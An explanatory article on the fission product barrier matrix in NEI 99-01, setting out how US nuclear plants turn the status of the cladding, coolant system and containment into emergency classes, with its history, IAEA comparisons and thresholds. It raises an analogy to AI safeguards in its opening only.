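# The fission product barrier matrix in nuclear emergency classification, and whether AI safeguards could be classified the same way

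## The four emergency classes and the three barriers

The fission product barrier matrix is a table for judging how serious an accident at a nuclear power plant is. Operators of US plants use it to check three barriers between the reactor's radioactive material and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment. Each barrier counts as intact, potentially lost or lost, and the combination determines which emergency class the plant declares to the authorities. The matrix comes from NEI 99-01, guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, writes and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses. AI developers also place several safeguards between a model's dangerous capabilities and the public, which raises the question of whether a similar table could work for them.

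### Fission products and the barriers that hold them

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, mostly uranium. The fragments, called fission products, include radioactive forms of iodine, cesium, xenon and krypton. They pose most of the danger to people nearby in a reactor accident. Iodine collects in the thyroid of anyone who inhales or swallows it. Xenon and krypton, which are chemically inert gases, pass through filters.

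Fission products also keep giving off heat after operators stop the chain reaction. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, this decay heat is close to 200 megawatts just after shutdown and still some 15 megawatts a day later. Without water to carry it away, this heat alone raises the fuel's temperature until the cladding fails, and fission products can then escape their first barrier. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (NEI 99-01, Revision 6, 2012) notes that even in a reactor already shut down, fuel damage may begin within an hour of the water dropping below the fuel, depending on how long ago the shutdown was.

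Two types of reactor are common in the United States. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid while it carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators. Thin tubes in the steam generators separate the cooling water from a second circuit, where water boils into steam that drives the turbine. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. This reactor's containment has two connected chambers, a drywell around the vessel and a wetwell with a pool of water that condenses escaping steam.

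Both types have the same three barriers. The first is the cladding, the wall of the sealed metal tube that holds a stack of ceramic fuel pellets. The second is the reactor coolant system, the closed circuit of vessel, pipes, pumps and valves that holds the water and surrounds thousands of these tubes. The third is the containment, a strong steel or concrete structure that encloses most of that circuit. NEI defines the boundaries of each barrier as follows.

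| Barrier | Pressurized water reactor | Boiling water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | The cladding material that contains the fuel pellets | The zirconium alloy or stainless steel tubes that contain the fuel pellets |
| Reactor coolant system | The primary side (the circuit that touches the fuel) and its connections, up to and including the safety and relief valves on the pressurizer (the tank that controls pressure) and the primary isolation valves | The reactor vessel and all coolant piping, up to and including the isolation valves |
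| Containment | The containment building and its connections, up to and including the outermost containment isolation valves; also the main steam, feedwater and blowdown lines outside the building, up to and including the outermost isolation valve on the secondary side | The drywell, the wetwell, the paths between them and other connections, up to and including the outermost containment isolation valves |

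Containment depends on valves as much as walls, because pipes have to pass through it and a valve that sticks open can leave a path to the outside even if the structure is intact. The pressurized water column includes steam lines for a related reason. If a steam generator tube leaks, reactor coolant enters the second circuit and can travel along a steam line out of the building, so the barrier has to extend along that line to the last valve that could stop the coolant.

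The barriers are an example of defense in depth, the practice of layering protections so that no single failure causes harm. According to NEI, any one barrier that stays intact prevents a significant release. However, the barriers' failures are not independent, because the heat that damages cladding can then threaten the coolant system and the containment.

### The four emergency classes

The NRC sorts emergencies into four classes by their actual or potential effects and by the response they require. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines each class and gives its purpose.

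The lowest class is the Notification of Unusual Event, or Unusual Event, a situation that "could potentially degrade the plant's level of safety". Declaring one brings the operating staff to readiness and starts the first steps of a response. An Alert is for events that do or could "substantially degrade the plant safety". It makes emergency personnel available and keeps offsite authorities informed of the plant's status. A Site Area Emergency means actual or likely "major failures of plant functions that protect the public". The plant then staffs its emergency response centers and sends out monitoring teams, and the people who would carry out a nearby evacuation go to their duty stations. The highest class, the General Emergency, means actual or imminent "substantial reactor core damage, with the potential for uncontrolled releases of radioactive material". It sets off protective actions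 for the public that the authorities have planned in advance.

Each definition also covers security events. An armed attack that takes physical control of a plant away from its staff is a General Emergency even if the fuel is undamaged.

The classes also differ in how much radiation the NRC expects to reach the public. The NRC compares expected doses with the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) protective action guides, which are projected doses at which officials should consider measures such as evacuation. For the early phase of an accident, the guides range from 1 to 5 rem. The NRC expects any release in an Alert to stay far below them, and any release in a Site Area Emergency to stay below them beyond the site boundary. In a General Emergency, it expects doses above them offsite. NEI sets dose thresholds that rise tenfold with each class. A projected whole-body dose at or beyond the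 site boundary of more than 10 millirem is enough for an Alert, more than 100 for a Site Area Emergency, and more than 1,000 (1 rem) for a General Emergency. For comparison, an average US resident receives roughly 620 millirem a year from all sources, including medical scans.

Operators who waited for such doses would often declare an emergency too late. State and local officials need time to organize an evacuation, and classifying by the condition of the plant is meant to give them that time before any radioactive material has escaped. Declaring too high a class is also a risk, because people can be harmed during an unnecessary evacuation. NEI describes the scheme as an attempt to balance the two risks.

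### Emergency action levels and barrier thresholds

The definitions are too general to apply in a control room during an accident, when people could argue at length about what counts as a substantial degradation of safety. Plants therefore work out beforehand what each class means in terms of their own instruments. An initiating condition is a kind of event that belongs in a class, such as a loss of all alternating-current power. An emergency action level is the observable trigger for that condition, such as the emergency circuits having had no alternating-current power for 15 minutes. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), the plant must set each trigger in advance, fit it to its own site and be able to observe it.

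The trigger can be an instrument reading, the result of a calculation, an earthquake, or operators entering a particular emergency procedure. Many of the generic entries in NEI 99-01 have a blank marked "site-specific value", which each plant fills in from its own design. The aim is for two plants with similar events to declare the same class, even if their readings differ. The Emergency Director, the person at the plant with authority to declare an emergency, makes the decision under a 15-minute limit.

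NEI gives barrier thresholds the same function as emergency action levels. An emergency action level leads directly to a class, while a barrier threshold determines only the status of one barrier, and the class then depends on how many barriers are affected and how badly.

A barrier that has met no threshold counts as intact. Otherwise, its status is Potential Loss or Loss. Potential Loss means that a reading shows a serious challenge to a barrier that has not yet been judged lost. Loss means that a reading shows the barrier no longer adequately contains fission products. For example, a pressurized water reactor has temperature sensors just above the fuel. A reading above about 700°F, where heat can begin to damage the cladding, puts the cladding into Potential Loss, and one above about 1,200°F puts it into Loss.

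"Loss" has a milder meaning in this scheme than in ordinary speech. It means that enough of a barrier has failed for emergency planners to stop relying on it. One threshold for Loss of the cladding is a level of radioactivity in the coolant that NEI estimates corresponds to damage in about 2 to 5 percent of the cladding, so the great majority of the tubes could still be sound.

### Where the matrix sits in the whole scheme

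The matrix is one of seven categories of trigger in Revision 6, each with its own letter code. The categories that apply depend on the operating mode, which is roughly how hot the reactor is and whether it is producing power.

| Category | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Abnormal radiation levels and radioactive releases | All modes until the plant has permanently removed its fuel |
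| C | System malfunctions in a cold or refueling reactor | Cold shutdown, refueling, and with all fuel out of the vessel |
| E | Damage to a cask of spent fuel in dry storage | All modes |
| F | Fission product barriers (the matrix) | Power operation, startup, hot standby and hot shutdown |
| H | Fires, earthquakes, attacks and other hazards | All modes until the plant has permanently removed its fuel |
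| S | System malfunctions in a hot or operating reactor | Power operation, startup, hot standby and hot shutdown |
| PD | Events at a permanently defueled plant | After permanent removal of the fuel |

The matrix applies above a coolant temperature of about 200°F, when all three barriers are in place and the plant's instruments and safety systems are fully operational. Below that temperature, in cold shutdown, crews may open systems for maintenance and take instruments out of service, and for refueling they unbolt the lid of the reactor vessel. Counting barriers would then produce alarms about openings the crew made on purpose.

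Reactor temperature also affects how other failures are classified. A plant that loses all alternating-current power for 15 minutes while the reactor is hot declares a Site Area Emergency under category S. The same loss in cold shutdown is an Alert under category C, because the water is cooler and there is more time to act.

Category A deliberately overlaps with the matrix. A bad accident will often break barriers and raise radiation readings at about the same time, and either route can then lead to the right class. Category A also catches releases that the matrix would miss. The clearest case is spent fuel cooling in a storage pool, which still has its cladding but is no longer inside the reactor coolant system. Revision 6 gave these pools their own water-level triggers after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan led the NRC to order better pool instruments. The matrix has no entry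 for an Unusual Event, the lowest class. Small coolant leaks and modest rises in coolant radioactivity come under category S instead.

NEI 99-01 is for large reactors that depend on pumps and other powered equipment for safety. NEI 07-01 covers large passive designs such as the AP1000, which rely more on gravity and natural circulation. Revision 6 of NEI 99-01 does not apply to small modular reactors.

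### The standing of the guidance

Federal regulations require every plant's emergency plan to contain a standard scheme of classes and action levels, but they do not prescribe the barrier matrix. The NRC first issued guidance on action levels in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. The document that became its main standard for reviewing them followed in November 1980. Industry then took over much of the drafting. The NRC says it endorsed an industry method in 1992, Revision 4 of NEI 99-01 in 2003, and Revision 5, which expanded the guidance on hostile attacks, in February 2008.

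Revision 6 followed in November 2012. Thaggard (2013), then acting head of the NRC's preparedness division, found it acceptable on March 28, 2013, in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-01, Revision 6*. He calls the revision "a significant change" to the method and reminds plants that replacing a whole scheme requires a license amendment. The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied for amendments to move to Revision 6 in March 2015 and was still sending supplements in January 2016, before the NRC issued them.

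NEI published Revision 7 in September 2024, and the NRC endorsed it in Revision 7 of its Regulatory Guide 1.101. The NRC's official notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2025), dates the guide to September 25, 2025 and says that plants generally don't have to comply with it. A plant may keep its current scheme or justify another method.

Much of the revision removes triggers for the two lowest classes, Unusual Event and Alert. NEI (2024) cut several Unusual Events, including minor releases of radioactivity and the loss of all but one power source in a cold reactor, reasoning that staff could handle them without activating the emergency plan. It also dropped an Alert trigger that depended on samples of liquid releases, because collecting and analyzing them could take hours and the plant has only minutes to classify an event. The matrix itself changed little from Revision 6 to Revision 7. For boiling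 water reactors, the coolant-radioactivity threshold for Loss of the cladding is now based on 2 percent cladding failure, because most plants' damage-assessment tools work in percentages, though plants may keep the older basis, a concentration of radioactive iodine. NEI also removed a row for "other indications" because plants seldom used it.

It is unclear how many plants, if any, have converted. In June 2026, Young (2026) proposed a further adjustment for boiling water reactors on NEI's behalf in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*. The adjustment is outside the barrier matrix and is open to plants that have implemented Revision 7 or will apply to do so, but the proposal does not name any.

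The underlying regulations may change too. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed on July 1, 2026, would amend Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which contains the requirement for a classification scheme. Power Magazine counted 17 measures in the 553-page proposal, including one on emergency preparedness. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes that part as creating "more adaptable pathways". It is uncertain whether those pathways would change the four classes or the matrix.

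## How the barrier count sets the emergency class

Once operators have given each barrier a status, three rules turn the statuses into an emergency class. NEI states them in a line each:

- **Alert:** Loss or Potential Loss of the cladding or the reactor coolant system.
- **Site Area Emergency:** Loss or Potential Loss of any two barriers.
- **General Emergency:** two barriers in Loss, with the remaining one in either Loss or Potential Loss.

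The plant declares the highest emergency class whose rule it meets. Meeting one threshold is enough to change a barrier's status, and meeting further thresholds for the same barrier does not add to the count.

Three barriers with three possible statuses each make 27 combinations. Each row of the table gives one combination of statuses for the cladding and the coolant system, and the last three columns give the emergency class for each containment status.

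| Cladding | Reactor coolant system | Containment intact | Containment in Potential Loss | Containment in Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | No class | No class | No class |
| Intact | Potential Loss | Alert | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| Intact | Loss | Alert | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| Potential Loss | Intact | Alert | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
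| Loss | Intact | Alert | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| Potential Loss | Potential Loss | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| Potential Loss | Loss | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency |
| Loss | Potential Loss | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency |
| Loss | Loss | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency | General Emergency |

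Four combinations give a General Emergency, 16 give a Site Area Emergency and four give an Alert. The other three give no class under these rules, but the plant may still have to declare an emergency under another category.

The difference between Potential Loss and Loss matters only when deciding between a Site Area Emergency and a General Emergency. For classes below General Emergency, a warning reading (Potential Loss) counts as much as a failed barrier (Loss). A General Emergency requires at least two barriers in Loss, so three Potential Losses together are still a Site Area Emergency.

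NEI requires each plant to provide an aid, such as a flow diagram, a sheet of check boxes or a points score, so that operators do not have to work through the rules from memory. The NRC may ask for changes to keep these aids consistent across the industry. A points score also shows how much each barrier counts. As an illustration, a Potential Loss of the cladding or the coolant system could score 4 points and a Loss 5, while the containment scores only 2 and 3. Setting an Alert at 4 points, a Site Area Emergency at 6 and a General Emergency at 12 reproduces all 27 entries, though other sets of numbers would work too. If the cladding and the coolant system are both lost (10 points), a Potential Loss of the containment adds the 2 points needed for a General Emergency.

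### Differences within one class

The 16 combinations that make a Site Area Emergency include different accidents. A plant that has lost both its cladding and its coolant system is in the same class as a plant where both are only in Potential Loss. The first plant needs only a Potential Loss of the containment to reach a General Emergency, while the second needs at least two barriers to get worse.

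In 12 of the 16 Site Area Emergency combinations, a change in one barrier is enough to reach a General Emergency. The other four have no barrier in Loss and need changes in two barriers. Six of the 12 need a larger change than the rest. They have one barrier lost, one potentially lost and one intact, and the intact barrier would have to go straight to Loss, as the containment might if a valve stuck open.

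NEI therefore tells Emergency Directors in a Site Area Emergency to keep track of how far the plant is from a General Emergency. If the cladding and the coolant system are both lost, staff should frequently check how much radioactivity is inside the containment and whether the containment is sound. If both are only in Potential Loss, the director can be more confident that there is no immediate need to escalate. The class also doesn't show trends. A leak from the coolant system can grow steadily, increasing the risk to the public, while the plant remains at an Alert.

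Revision 6 also used the barrier count outside the matrix. Its development team drew up a list of attributes for each class and checked the scheme's initiating conditions against them. One attribute of a Site Area Emergency was that the event could soon lead to the loss or potential loss of several barriers. That covers a hot reactor that has lost all alternating-current power but still has three intact barriers. The NRC did not endorse the attributes, and NEI dropped them from Revision 7 because the industry no longer needed them.

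### Origins of the count

The first appendix of NUREG-0654, the NRC's main review standard of 1980, gave example initiating conditions for each class instead of a barrier matrix. Plants derived their own instrument readings from these examples. Many of the examples were specific events that operators would have to recognize, but one for a General Emergency was already a barrier count: loss of two of the three barriers with potential loss of the third.

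Mlynczak and Stern based a classification scheme on the barrier count in *Fission product barrier emergency event classification and response system*. They applied for a US patent on October 18, 1984, and received it on April 14, 1987. It expired in April 1995 because of unpaid fees.

Mlynczak and Stern began their argument with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators then usually responded to trouble by identifying the event and finding the procedure for it, so if they identified the wrong event, they also followed the wrong procedure. After the accident, the federal government required procedures that operators could follow from symptoms alone. But to classify an emergency, according to Mlynczak and Stern, most plants still expected operators to name the event and look it up in a list. This kept the source of error that the two inventors considered most significant at Three Mile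 Island.

Operators can classify an emergency from the barrier count before they know its cause. Fission products in the coolant are evidence of damaged cladding whether the cause was a blocked channel, a failed pump or something nobody has thought of.

To justify the count, the patent relates the radiation dose outside the plant to six terms:

dose ∝ source × weather × site × fuel leak × coolant system leak × containment leak

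The source term covers the amount of radioactive material in the fuel, its form and how easily it turns to vapor. It depends on the reactor's power, how long the reactor has run, the type of fuel and the time since shutdown. The weather term covers conditions at the time of the release, and the site term covers the population nearby. Operators cannot change these during an accident, so Mlynczak and Stern treat them as constants. An accident changes the last three terms, which depend on how fast the cladding, the coolant system and the containment leak.

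Because the terms multiply, one leak term close to zero keeps the dose close to zero, even if the others are large. This is the mathematical version of the claim that any single intact barrier prevents a significant release.

The number of failed barriers is a fair guide to severity because each failure can greatly increase the release. Suppose that each intact barrier lets through one thousandth of the material that reaches it, and a failed barrier lets through everything. With three intact barriers, one billionth of the material gets out. One failure raises that to a millionth, two failures to a thousandth, and three failures release all of it. Each failure therefore multiplies the release by a thousand. Real barriers do not fit this model exactly. For example, three barriers that each let through a tenth release a thousandth in total, the same as two failed barriers and one intact one,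 but a scheme that counts failures could put the two cases in different classes.

Mlynczak and Stern call their formula qualitative. They write that calculating the three leak terms during an accident would be extremely difficult, so operators should instead judge whether each barrier still works well enough. One breached barrier means an Alert, two a Site Area Emergency and three a General Emergency. Because each barrier has two possible statuses instead of three, there are eight combinations instead of 27.

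The inventors did put numbers into the formula to choose a starting value for the fuel. They assumed a containment that leaks 2 percent of its volume a day, four times the permitted rate, and a coolant system leak typically near 100 gallons a minute. With those leaks, the coolant would typically need around 500 microcuries of radioactivity per cubic centimeter to give someone at the site boundary 500 millirem a year. The plant's engineers would then adjust the criteria until each of the eight combinations produced its own recognizable set of readings in the control room. Revision 6 of NEI 99-01 uses 300 microcuries of iodine per gram of coolant as a sign of lost cladding, which is of the same order, though the two measures are not identical.

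The patent has no Potential Loss status, but it accounts for barriers that are about to fail. Operators count a barrier as breached once they can no longer prevent the breach. When only one barrier still works, they estimate how long it will last and compare that with the time needed to notify the authorities and evacuate people. If they expect the barrier to fail first, they count it as breached already. The current rule also lets operators declare a General Emergency before the third barrier fails, because a Potential Loss of that barrier is enough. It relies on preset readings, which are easier to use in an emergency than an estimate of the time remaining.

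The barrier count can also mislead, because a barrier that counts as intact can still have a small leak term in the multiplication. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 5 to Revision 6 Change Summary* (2012) reprints the NRC staff's description of such a case, given in answer to a question about Revision 5. A steam generator tube breaks, a relief valve sticks open, and the coolant contains a temporary spike of iodine too small to meet the coolant-activity threshold. The coolant system and the containment are lost but the cladding counts as intact, so the class is Site Area Emergency. Yet many plants' safety analyses of this accident project doses at the site boundary above the EPA's protective action guides, which is the level for a General Emergency. These analyses are deliberately pessimistic, but the NRC considers them credible. Plants therefore have to assess doses as well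 as barriers.

In 1992, the NRC endorsed NUMARC/NESP-007, an industry method from the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), which later became part of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). It is unclear whether the patent influenced the method. NEI 99-01 grew out of NUMARC/NESP-007, and users' difficulties shaped its later revisions. NEI's *Methodology for Development of Emergency Action Levels* (2008), Revision 5, incorporated answers to questions that plants had raised while converting to Revision 4.

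### Why containment weighs less

The patent treats the three barriers alike, so a breach of the containment alone is an Alert. Under Revision 6, the same breach has no class in the matrix. NEI says the rules give more weight to the cladding and the coolant system than to the containment.

The patent's formula does not explain this difference, since the loss of any single barrier leaves two leak terms near zero. The reactor's condition in each case explains it better. Damaged cladding has already let fission products into the coolant, and a leaking coolant system is losing the water that keeps the fuel cool. Either problem can grow into a more serious accident. A containment valve that sticks open during normal operation releases very little and does not heat the fuel.

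The open valve still matters, because the plant would lack its last barrier if an accident began. The plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits in its license, therefore require the operator to restore the containment within a set time or shut the reactor down.

The containment has a lower weight only when it is the only barrier affected. Once the cladding or the coolant system is also affected, the containment counts as a full barrier. Its condition often determines whether a serious accident becomes a General Emergency, because the other two barriers usually fail first.

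A plant can be in a General Emergency even if its containment is not leaking. NEI notes that after severe core damage it is hard to predict whether the containment will hold, so an intact containment is not enough reason to stay at a lower class. Some thresholds for Potential Loss of the containment are therefore based on damage to the core. One is a radiation level inside the building that corresponds to the failure of about 20 percent of the cladding, which a plant can reach while the containment is completely sound.

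### The deleted Unusual Event for containment

Revision 5 had a fourth rule, which made any Loss or Potential Loss of the containment an Unusual Event. That rule would have filled two of the three "no class" entries in the table. An industry member proposed deleting it through the NRC's question-and-answer process, but the NRC refused because that process was only for clarifying existing guidance, and a change this fundamental required a new revision. NEI deleted the rule in Revision 6.

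The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a simpler scheme with fewer inappropriate Unusual Events. It also pointed to a contradiction in Revision 5. The notes told users not to declare the containment lost just because it had exceeded a license limit, unless an event in progress required the containment, but the rule could produce an Unusual Event where the notes implied that none was necessary.

To show that the rule was unnecessary, the Nuclear Energy Institute reviewed each containment threshold for pressurized water reactors. It asked whether the condition could arise while the cladding and the coolant system were intact and, if so, whether another part of the scheme already covered it.

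| Containment condition | Can it arise with the other barriers intact? | Class without the deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive gas mixture | No. The hydrogen comes from very hot cladding reacting with water, which means that both other barriers are affected | At least a Site Area Emergency |
| Radiation matching 20 percent cladding failure | No, both other barriers are affected | At least a Site Area Emergency |
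| Failure to restore core cooling within 15 minutes | No, the coolant system is affected | At least an Alert |
| Pressure above the design limit | Only if the systems that control containment pressure have failed | Unusual Event under category S if the coolant system is intact |
| High pressure with too little pressure-reducing equipment running | Yes, for example after a steam pipe breaks | Unusual Event under category S |
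| Open path to the outside after the containment should have closed | Yes, for example after a steam pipe breaks | Unusual Event under category S |
| Steam generator leak of 10 to 25 gallons a minute, with steam escaping outside | Yes | None |

Deleting the old rule alone would have left several of the conditions that can arise alone without a class, so NEI added a new Unusual Event to another category, S. It covers failures to close the containment or control its pressure, which are only part of what the old rule covered.

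Only the small steam generator leak no longer has any emergency class. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that the limit of 10 gallons a minute had been a mistake since Revision 4, which took it from a different type of leak. NUMARC/NESP-007 had used 25 gallons a minute for leaks of known origin, including steam generator leaks, because operators could easily detect a leak of that size with ordinary instruments. Measuring 10 gallons a minute would be extremely difficult while steam was escaping and pressures were changing. The institute judged leaks between 10 and 25 gallons a minute too minor to justify declaring an emergency.

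The case is strong for the thresholds in the table, but the detailed analysis covers only pressurized water reactors, whose containment thresholds are more complicated, even though the rule disappeared for boiling water reactors too. The analysis also leaves out thresholds that plants write for themselves and those that rest on the Emergency Director's judgment. If a director considers the containment lost for an unforeseen reason while the other barriers are intact, the matrix assigns no class, and the director has to look elsewhere in the scheme.

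Revision 7 further raised the threshold for declaring an emergency. In a cold reactor, an unplanned loss of coolant lasting 15 minutes used to be an Unusual Event. NEI removed that classification because a cold reactor has plenty of water available and plants usually have many technical staff on site around the clock during a shutdown. The lowest class for such a loss is now an Alert, which requires a significant drop in water level or a prolonged loss of level readings.

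### The IAEA's version of the count

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance for member states also classifies accidents by their effect on the barriers. The IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) has no Unusual Event. Its lowest class is an Alert, followed by a Facility Emergency, which calls for protective actions only on the site. The top two classes have the same names as in the United States.

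The schemes differ most when a single barrier is affected.

| Barrier affected | Mlynczak and Stern | Revision 5 | Revision 6 | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment only | Alert | Unusual Event | No class | Alert |
| Cladding or coolant system only | Alert | Alert | Alert | Facility Emergency |

The IAEA also gives the containment less weight, but its guidance still calls for an Alert when the containment alone fails. One example is a visible crack in the concrete after a severe earthquake. In an IAEA Alert, staff assess the problem, limit its consequences and raise the readiness of the on-site response. In practice, this Alert is close to the US Unusual Event that NEI deleted.

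The IAEA explains the lower weight by noting that a release is possible only after at least two barriers have failed, and that one of them must be the fuel barrier or the coolant system for the release to involve material from the core or the coolant. In a reactor with three barriers, any two failures meet the second condition, so it matters only in reactors with more barriers, such as the Canadian CANDU design. There the IAEA counts a fourth barrier, the calandria vessel, which is a tank around the tubes that hold the fuel. The calandria and the containment could both fail while the fuel and the coolant system remain intact.

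These criteria have no Potential Loss status. They treat a barrier as either intact or not, and a criterion applies as soon as the plant meets it or staff expect that it will. To look ahead, the IAEA has analysts start with the barriers, then examine the safety functions that protect each barrier, such as heat removal, and finally the equipment each function depends on. The analysts then work in the opposite direction. If a single pump is making up for a leak, they ask how long its water tank will last, which function would fail once the tank was empty, and which barrier that failure would threaten.

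The IAEA's forecast can show that a plant is close to a higher class even when no barrier has changed status. But it requires users to make a technical judgment about how equipment will perform, while NEI's Potential Loss usually requires only a reading that has crossed a preset value.

The dose levels differ even where the class names match. The IAEA lets each country set its own criteria, but for a General Emergency it suggests a whole-body dose of 100 millisieverts (10 rem) in the first seven days. NEI's threshold is 1 rem. The IAEA's Site Area Emergency begins at a tenth of the General Emergency criterion, so a projected dose just above 1 rem would be a Site Area Emergency under the IAEA's suggested figures and a General Emergency at a US plant.

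## Judging the fuel cladding and the reactor coolant system

Operators cannot see the cladding or most of the coolant system during an accident, so they infer the state of both barriers from temperatures, pressures, water levels and radiation readings. An inference that is sound in one accident can be wrong in another. Many of the thresholds come from the plant's emergency operating procedures, the written instructions operators follow in an accident.

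Preset readings cannot cover every case, so each barrier also has thresholds that depend on the Emergency Director's judgment. If staff cannot monitor a barrier, NEI advises the director to consider declaring it potentially lost.

### Radioactivity in the coolant

During normal operation, some of the iodine, xenon and krypton from fission drifts out of the fuel pellets and collects in the narrow gap between the pellets and the cladding. If the cladding breaks, this material escapes into the coolant, so radioactivity in the coolant is direct evidence of damaged cladding.

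Under Revision 6, the cladding is in Loss if the coolant contains more than 300 microcuries per gram of dose-equivalent iodine-131. (A microcurie is 37,000 radioactive decays a second.) Coolant contains several forms of iodine, and they give the thyroid different doses. The dose-equivalent value is the concentration of iodine-131 that, on its own, would give the same dose to someone who inhaled it as the actual mixture would. Chemists calculate it by weighting each form of iodine and adding up the results:

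dose-equivalent iodine-131 = sum over all forms of iodine of (concentration × dose per microcurie ÷ dose per microcurie of iodine-131)

Under one common set of dose factors, a microcurie of iodine-133 counts about a sixth as much as a microcurie of iodine-131. A gram of coolant with 200 microcuries of iodine-131 and 600 of iodine-133 therefore contains 800 microcuries of iodine, but its dose-equivalent value is about 300 microcuries.

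NEI chose 300 because it is higher than an iodine spike would normally reach. A reactor can run with tiny defects in a few tubes. When it shuts down or its pressure drops, iodine washes out of those tubes and raises the concentration for some hours, although nothing new has broken. The 300 figure is also far above the limit for sustained operation in plant licenses, which is often about 1 microcurie per gram or less.

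A rough calculation shows how this concentration can correspond to NEI's estimate of 2 to 5 percent cladding damage. The *Core Damage Assessment Methodology* (1984) for Wolf Creek Generating Station, a pressurized water reactor in Kansas, puts the iodine-131 in the fuel at 98 million curies. Suppose that the reactor holds 240 metric tons of coolant and that 2 percent of the iodine is in the gaps. At 300 microcuries per gram, the coolant contains 72,000 curies. The gaps contain about 2 million curies, so roughly 3.7 percent of the tubes must have released the iodine in their gaps. If the gaps held only 1 percent of the iodine, the same coolant reading would mean twice as much damage. The share in the gaps depends on the power at which the fuel has run and for how long, which is one reason a single concentration corresponds to a range of damage.

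The concentration can also be misleadingly low. After a leak, emergency pumps may add a large amount of clean water. If that doubles the amount of water mixed with the iodine, the concentration halves even though the damage is the same. Wolf Creek's engineers correct for this dilution, radioactive decay, and the reactor's recent power level. An Emergency Director with 15 minutes doesn't have time for such corrections, but the engineers do because they use their method to plan the plant's recovery, after staff have finished estimating the doses from a release.

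Collecting and analyzing a sample of highly radioactive coolant could take several hours, according to NEI, so the result can come too late. NEI therefore treats the sample as a backup to other indications, and a plant with a suitable radiation monitor on the coolant can use that instead.

The iodine threshold also doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage. Wolf Creek's engineers look for different substances at each stage: krypton, xenon and iodine for broken cladding, cesium and tellurium for overheated pellets, and strontium, barium and lanthanum for melted fuel. The matrix needs only one status for the cladding, so the status is Loss whether 5 percent of the tubes have broken or the core has partly melted.

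Revision 7's new basis, 2 percent cladding failure, applies to both reactor types. NEI expects it to standardize how plants calculate their readings. Because 2 percent is the bottom of the older range, some plants may declare Loss earlier after switching to Revision 7. For example, at a plant where 300 microcuries per gram corresponded to 4 percent damage, the new threshold would be near 150. Engineers still have to convert 2 percent into something operators can measure, so they still face uncertainty about how much iodine each broken tube releases.

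### Temperatures above the core

Core exit thermocouples, the temperature sensors above the fuel in a pressurized water reactor, give results much faster than a coolant sample. Plants can set their own temperature thresholds or use NEI's values of 700°F for Potential Loss and 1,200°F for Loss.

The 700°F threshold is based on the boiling point of water under pressure. At a normal operating pressure of about 2,250 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 653°F, and steam in contact with it stays near that temperature. To reach 700°F, the steam has to pick up more heat from fuel that water no longer covers, which makes it superheated steam. A reading above 700°F is therefore a sign that part of the core is uncovered and at risk of heat damage. At 1,200°F, the steam is so far above its boiling point that the core must be seriously short of cooling.

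This reasoning depends on the pressure. NEI describes 700°F as the temperature at which superheated steam can form if the coolant system is intact. After a large leak, the pressure may be much lower. At 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545°F, so steam at 600°F would already be superheated even though the reading was 100°F below the threshold. Operators would depend on water level or another indication to recognize the problem before the reading reached 700°F.

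The sensors also measure the temperature of the steam, not the cladding. In an uncovered core, heat flows from the cladding into the steam, so the cladding must be hotter. The hottest tubes may also be some distance from any sensor. A broken sensor can instead give a high reading when the core is cool. Some plants' procedures therefore require several high readings, for example five above 1,200°F, before operators start the response to inadequate core cooling. NEI lets those plants use the same requirement in the threshold.

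The fuel cladding and the coolant system are also both in Potential Loss if the steam generators can no longer remove enough heat from the coolant. This threshold does not apply if operators have reduced the heat removal on purpose, as their procedures may require in unusual accidents.

### Water level and time

The fuel needs water around it, so a low water level in the reactor vessel gives warning before damage occurs. In Revision 6, a low level at a pressurized water reactor puts the cladding into Potential Loss. Plants set the threshold at either the level where their emergency procedures require prompt action to restore cooling, or approximately the top of the active fuel, the part of the tubes that contains pellets.

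Low water level on its own was never enough for Loss. How hot the fuel gets depends on how long it stays uncovered and whether any new water is reaching it. Revision 7 adds both factors:

- **Potential Loss:** the level has been at or below the plant's set value for more than 15 minutes, with no water being injected.
- **Loss:** the level has been at or below a set value for longer than a time that the plant chooses, again with no injection.

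Babcock & Wilcox reactors have an additional version that uses the water level in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water from the vessel to a steam generator. This version's limits are 15 minutes for Potential Loss and 60 minutes for Loss.

NEI made the change for two reasons. It wanted a way to recognize lost cladding that didn't depend on the core exit thermocouples. Also, the level instruments in reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox and by Combustion Engineering do not cover the full height of the core, so operators there may be able to tell that the water has fallen below a certain point but not how far. The time since it fell below that point helps them estimate what has happened to the fuel.

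A fixed time limit cannot suit every accident because decay heat falls steeply in the first day after shutdown. Fuel that loses its water immediately heats up much faster than fuel that loses it the next day, so the same 60 minutes could cause severe damage in one case and little in the other.

The condition about injection could also delay a declaration. Read literally, it means a pump delivering far too little water would keep the level threshold from applying, even if the core remained uncovered. The temperature thresholds would still apply, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of threshold.

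### Water level in boiling water reactors

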